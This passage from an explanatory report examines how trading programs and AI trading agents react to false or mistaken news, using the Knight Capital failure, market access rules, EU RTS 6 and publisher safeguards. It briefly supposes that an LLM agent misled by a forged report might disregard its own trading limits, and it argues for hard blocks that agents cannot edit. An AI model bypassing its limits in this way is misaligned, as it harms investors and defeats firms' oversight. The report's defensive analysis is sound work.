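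The bands end at 4 a.m. because, according to the SEC, many companies publish results before the market opens, and a band based on the previous day's prices would stop share prices from adjusting to those results. The exchanges call the arrangement a first phase and will propose permanent rules after studying overnight trading. In *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), the exchange operator MEMX reported that 74% of the members it polled wanted LULD to cover all trading hours. MEMX itself was unsure whether halts are useful when the band is fixed.

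Europe has no market-wide halt like the American one, according to Optiver's *5 things you should know about*. (Optiver, a trading firm, says the same of Asia-Pacific, but Korea does have one.) EU law instead requires each trading venue to be able to pause trading after a sharp price move, and venues choose their own thresholds. Trading in a share can therefore stop on one venue and continue on another.

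Crypto exchanges trade around the clock and have no common trading halt. In January 2024, hackers used the SEC's X account to falsely announce that the regulator had approved funds holding Bitcoin. According to the US Justice Department, Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 and then fell by more than $2,000 after the correction. Bitcoin was trading at about $46,000, so these moves were roughly 2% and 4%, and a 5% price band would probably not have blocked either.

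## Safeguards for publishers, brokers and trading firms

Exchanges pause trading only after prices have moved. Brokers and trading firms can act earlier by blocking an order before it reaches the exchange, and publishers can act before that by catching false text before they release it. The existing rules for firms guard mainly against faulty software. The standard example of such a fault is the failure at Knight Capital, which was unrelated to news.

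### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because a technician had missed one server when installing new software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

Knight's order router split each customer order (the "parent order") into smaller "child orders" for the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the completed shares, and Power Peg no longer stopped when it should. Nobody noticed because Knight did not retest it.

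In July 2012 Knight installed code for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server started Power Peg. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

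Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and this started Power Peg on those servers too.

A cap on Knight's total position would have helped, but a cap on the size of each order would not have, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. The account where the unwanted positions collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of $3.15 billion. If those positions grew at a steady pace, the account passed its limit in less than a second.

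Knight paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### What firms must check

The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010). The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that this applies to every order, whether a person or a program created it. The rule does not cover futures, so it would not have applied to the E-mini trades that followed the false AP tweet.

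Brokers also have to set the limits at sensible levels. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some ignore how much liquidity a stock has and how long that liquidity takes to return. An order that barely moves a large stock can push a thinly traded one down by several percent.

The EU's rules are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, requires firms to test algorithms away from the live market, cap the price, value and volume of orders, and have a kill switch. A program that repeats a strategy more than a set number of times must switch off until a designated person turns it back on.

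The table gives judgements of how these controls would work against a failure like Knight's and against a normal-sized order that a program places because of a false headline.

| Control | Failure like Knight's | Order placed on a false headline |
|---|---|---|
| Testing away from the live market | Could have found the broken counter | No help, since the program works as designed |
| Cap on each order | No help, since the orders were small | No help, unless the order is unusually large |
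| Limit on repeated orders | Would have stopped it early | No help with a single order |
| Limit on the total position | Would have stopped it within seconds | Limits the firm's loss |
| Kill switch | Stops further orders once someone uses it | Too late if the order has already traded |

If an AI trading agent sells 300 shares at the market price after a false report, the order would normally pass every check because its size and price are ordinary, the customer owns the shares, and the software is working. RTS 6 requires firms to plan for the loss or alteration of critical data, but it does not require a program to check whether news is true.

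RTS 6 also requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Prompt action on such an alert would have saved Knight most of its loss. But five seconds is slow when machines trade on text, as the response to the Michigan survey showed.

### How far the rules reach AI trading agents

Brokers opened their systems to customers' AI agents during 2026. Public's service started on 31 March and Robinhood's on 27 May, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* Robinhood's customers connect an outside agent through an open protocol that lets an LLM use the broker's tools, and Interactive Brokers now allows agents too, according to Wang and Saxena. By September, Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents.

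The market access rule covers these agents' orders, but it binds only the broker that sends them to the exchange. If a retail broker passes its customers' orders to a second broker, the second broker must apply the checks. SEC staff then treat the retail broker, not the individual investor, as the customer that must have a credit limit.

In either arrangement, the limits are poorly suited to the risk that many agents will act alike. If 400 investors each have a $30,000 limit and their agents all sell that much of the same stock, together they sell $12 million without breaching any limit. The SEC staff's answers describe limits for each customer and for the broker, but none for many customers selling the same stock at once.

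In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other US House Democrats wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, warning that agents trained on similar data "may produce correlated trading decisions" and that their output is hard to reproduce and audit. They also asked whether existing securities laws are enough or Congress needs to act, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). They gave Atkins until 31 July to reply.

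Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. They also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks had no kill switch for AI models or no procedure for reporting model failures.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, addresses AI directly in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A firm remains fully responsible for an algorithm that it buys from another company, and it must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithm's decisions. It should also consider retesting the algorithm after retraining a model or changing a data feed. The briefing is not binding, as ESMA (2026) noted when publishing it, but the rules it interprets are binding.

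Retesting is difficult when a firm rents its language model. Ren and colleagues note that vendors update hosted models, so the version a firm tested may not be the one now in use. A firm could ask the vendor for a fixed version, but would then miss later improvements.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must still decide for themselves how to control these tools. The guidance also recommends looking at the combined risk from several models that rely on the same data. A similar risk arises when many AI agents read the same false headline, but the guidance does not apply to those agents. The law firm Davis Polk reports that US bank regulators have promised to ask for comments on how banks should manage AI models.

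### What publishers and data vendors can do

On 10 October 2017, Dow Jones Newswires published headlines saying that Google would buy Apple, then worth about $800 billion, for $9 billion. The headlines came from a technology test and ran for about two minutes before Dow Jones removed them and apologised for a technical error. Apple's shares briefly rose by roughly 1%. Commentators suspected that trading programs had bought the shares, since few people would have believed the price, but no program is known to have done so.

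The remedy is to give test systems no connection to the live feed. RTS 6 requires trading firms to test algorithms away from live trading, but it does not bind publishers. Trading firms can also let test data into live trading. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not review its other controls, and it had a much larger failure ten months later.

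A machine-readable original publication date would have addressed the United case. Publishers can easily add one to new articles, but they would also have to add it to their archives, because the danger is that trading systems mistake old articles for new ones. An article that changes after publication needs two dates, one for the first version and one for the latest.

Having people approve AI-written text adds labor costs. LSEG publishes nearly 2,500 unreviewed AI summaries per business day. At one minute each, checking them would take about 42 hours a day, the work of five to six people. A vendor could have a reviewer check only the items most likely to move prices, such as those about earnings, takeovers and resignations. But software would have to pick them out, and it would miss some.

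A reviewer also needs a source to check the text against. This is easy for a summary of a company announcement, because the reviewer can read the announcement. The staff who handled the Emulex release and the tariff headline had a much harder task, and in both cases people approved false text.

Machine-readable labels let a trading firm set its own level of caution. LSEG already marks its AI summaries this way. Other labels could show whether a claim is confirmed, who made it, and whether an item is a test. A label has to stay with the text when somebody copies or rewrites it. David Faber's caveat about the tariff headline, for example, never reached CNBC's banner. Labels also lose their value if cautious publishers mark nearly everything as unconfirmed.

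Companies could sign their press releases digitally. A company would use a secret key to compute a code from the text, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the key's holder signed that exact text. A forger without the secret key could not produce a valid code. A signature would not have prevented Lyft's typing error, because it shows who issued a release, not whether the release is true.

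A missing signature is useful evidence of forgery only if nearly every company signs its releases. Suppose one in 10,000 releases is forged. If half of the genuine releases are signed, about 5,000 genuine releases arrive unsigned for each forgery, and a program that rejects every unsigned release is useless. If 99.9% are signed, only about ten genuine releases arrive unsigned for each forgery, and a person could check all 11 unsigned releases.

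Publishers can also make corrections easier for software to use by giving each item an identifier and including it in any correction that withdraws the item. A program then does not have to work out from prose which claim was wrong. This saves time only after somebody has noticed the error. Reuters withdrew its tariff story at 12:28, more than two hours after publishing it and long after prices had reversed.

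Corrections need signatures too, or a forger could issue a fake withdrawal of true news. A program should stop trading on a withdrawn item, but automatically reversing its earlier trades would be risky. If many programs sold on a false story and then all bought back at once, they could cause another sharp price move.

### What trading firms can do

A firm can require corroboration before its programs trade on a claim. As the tariff headline showed, the programs should count original sources, not outlets. If a report names no source, they should not count it as independent corroboration.

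Waiting for a second source costs money when the news is true. In the RavenPack study, prices made about 36% of their two-minute move in the first ten seconds after a flagged article. A program that waits ten seconds therefore misses about a third of that move, and one that waits for confirmation of a genuine exclusive may miss all of it.

This gives firms little reason to wait on ordinary news. Suppose, for illustration, that true news moves a price by 1% and that trading on a false item loses 5%. Waiting ten seconds then costs 0.36% on each true item and saves 5% on each false one, assuming the second source always exposes it. If *q* is the share of items that are false, waiting pays when

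5*q* > 0.36(1 − *q*),

which means when more than about one item in 15 is false. A reliable newswire makes far fewer mistakes than that. A firm that considers only its own profits will therefore trade at once on newswire items, although its orders may help to start a fall that harms other investors. The calculation favours waiting for a dramatic post from an unfamiliar account.

A firm can also trade immediately but in a smaller amount. The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets, sets the stake at 2*p* − 1 of the maximum for a bet that wins or loses the same sum, where *p* is the probability of winning. If *p* is the chance that a report is true, the program would take 10% of its full position at 55%, half at 75%, and 90% at 95%. The right stake depends heavily on the estimate of *p*, and a price rise does little to improve that estimate.

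In the toy model of a feedback loop, halving every program's first trade would roughly halve both the initial fall and the final fall. But *g* would stay the same, because programs that trade on prices would still respond to each 1% fall as before.

Limits work best outside the model that chooses the trades, because an LLM that misreads a report or relies on a forged one may also disregard its usual limit. ESMA similarly distinguishes between "soft blocks", which are warnings that human traders can dismiss, and "hard blocks", which they cannot override or avoid by splitting the order. An agent should face hard blocks that it cannot edit. In simulated markets, such limits reduced crashes but acted too late to prevent some of them.

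Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven published designs for AI agents and found none that enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the LLM. In four, the code lacked a component described in the design's own paper or documentation, and one of these was missing its risk agent. None of the seven can place live orders as released, so anyone who adapts one for real trading has to add both a broker connection and the limits.

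Finally, firms can keep records that connect each order to the text behind it. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader or client was responsible for an order, but this information doesn't show what the algorithm had read. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record, including time-stamped inputs, the model version, the agent's memory and the approval for each order. In their invented Nvidia case, such records would show that the "upgrade" headline was absent from the original news feed and that the agent used it again days later.

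A reviewer can then rerun the decision with and without the headline. One rerun is not enough, because an agent may decide differently on identical inputs. Tracing a mistake through a team of agents is harder. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, not specific to trading, in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but identified the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

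Records do not prevent a fall, but they could have settled who sold first after the AP tweet.

### The safeguards against six cases

The next table gives hindsight judgements, not measurements, of how each safeguard would have affected a trading program in six historical cases. "Stop" means the false text would not have gone out or the program would not have traded on it. "Reduce" means the program would have traded less, or for a shorter time. The table assumes that programs accept a company's own release without a second source, since waiting for one would delay every earnings trade.

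| Safeguard | Emulex | United | AP tweet | Dow Jones | Lyft | Tariffs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original publication dates | No help | Stop | No help | No help | No help | No help | Work on old archives |
| Separate test systems | No help | No help | No help | Stop | No help | No help | Extra equipment, no delay |
| Human approval before publication | No help | No help | No help | Stop | No help | No help | Seconds to minutes per item |
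| Machine-readable labels | No help | Reduce | No help | Stop | No help | Reduce | Missed true news if publishers overuse them |
| Signed company releases | Stop | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help | False alarms until most companies sign |
| Machine-readable corrections | No help | Reduce | Reduce | Reduce | Reduce | No help | Missed true news if someone forges a correction |
| Independent corroboration | No help | Stop | Stop | Stop | No help | Stop | Delay, and missed exclusives |
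| Comparison with known figures | No help | Stop, with the full article | No help | Stop | Stop | No help | False alarms on real surprises |
| Smaller trades on unconfirmed claims | No help | Reduce | Reduce | Reduce | No help | Reduce | Less profit from true news |
| Limits outside the model | Reduce | Reduce | Reduce | Reduce | Reduce | Reduce | Some sound trades blocked |
| Records of text and orders | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help | Storage, no delay |

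Human approval gets little credit because people had already approved or written most of these texts, and none of the six incidents is known to have involved AI-written text. It would have stopped the Dow Jones headlines only if it also covered test output. Corroboration would have stopped the tariff headline only if the program detected that the outlets were copying one another.

Of the three checks, independent corroboration would have caught the most false texts, four of the six. The other two began with what looked like a company's own release. A signature check would have caught the forged Emulex release, and a comparison with known figures would have caught the error in Lyft's. A program that used all three checks would therefore have caught all six.

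It would probably work less well against the next forgery, because a forger can also study the table. Hackers could post a story from several accounts at once, steal a company's signing key or choose believable numbers. The table also covers only programs that read text. People could still trade on a false story and move the price, and programs that follow prices would then trade in the same direction.

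### What the law can and cannot prevent

The law on false market information mainly targets people who deceive on purpose. US securities fraud requires intent to deceive, which is why the Emulex investors' lawsuit failed. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers people who should have known that the information they spread was false, though it allows for press freedom when journalists act in good faith.

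A forger who trades on the lie risks being caught under these laws, because trading leaves records. Mark Jakob went to prison over the Emulex forgery and had to hand over his profits. In the EU, RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their own and their clients' trading for manipulation, with alerts ready by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if people have to process them. These alerts may help catch a forger, but they come too late to protect anyone who has already traded on the forgery.

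The threat of prosecution is weaker for people who do not trade or who live beyond the reach of prosecutors. The Syrian Electronic Army seems to have had political motives for the AP tweet. US prosecutors charged three alleged members in 2016 but believed that two of them were in Syria.

Honest mistakes are harder to deter, because nobody chooses to make them. The law can only push firms to check more carefully, which they often have strong reasons to do already. Knight's $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what it lost from its own error. Heavier liability for publishers might prevent some mistakes, but it would also slow their reporting of true news.

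If an LLM invents a quotation and the person who publishes it believes it is real, nobody may have had the intent that US fraud law requires. Responsibility for an AI agent's trades is also unclear. Two US lawmakers have asked the SEC to clarify the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026).
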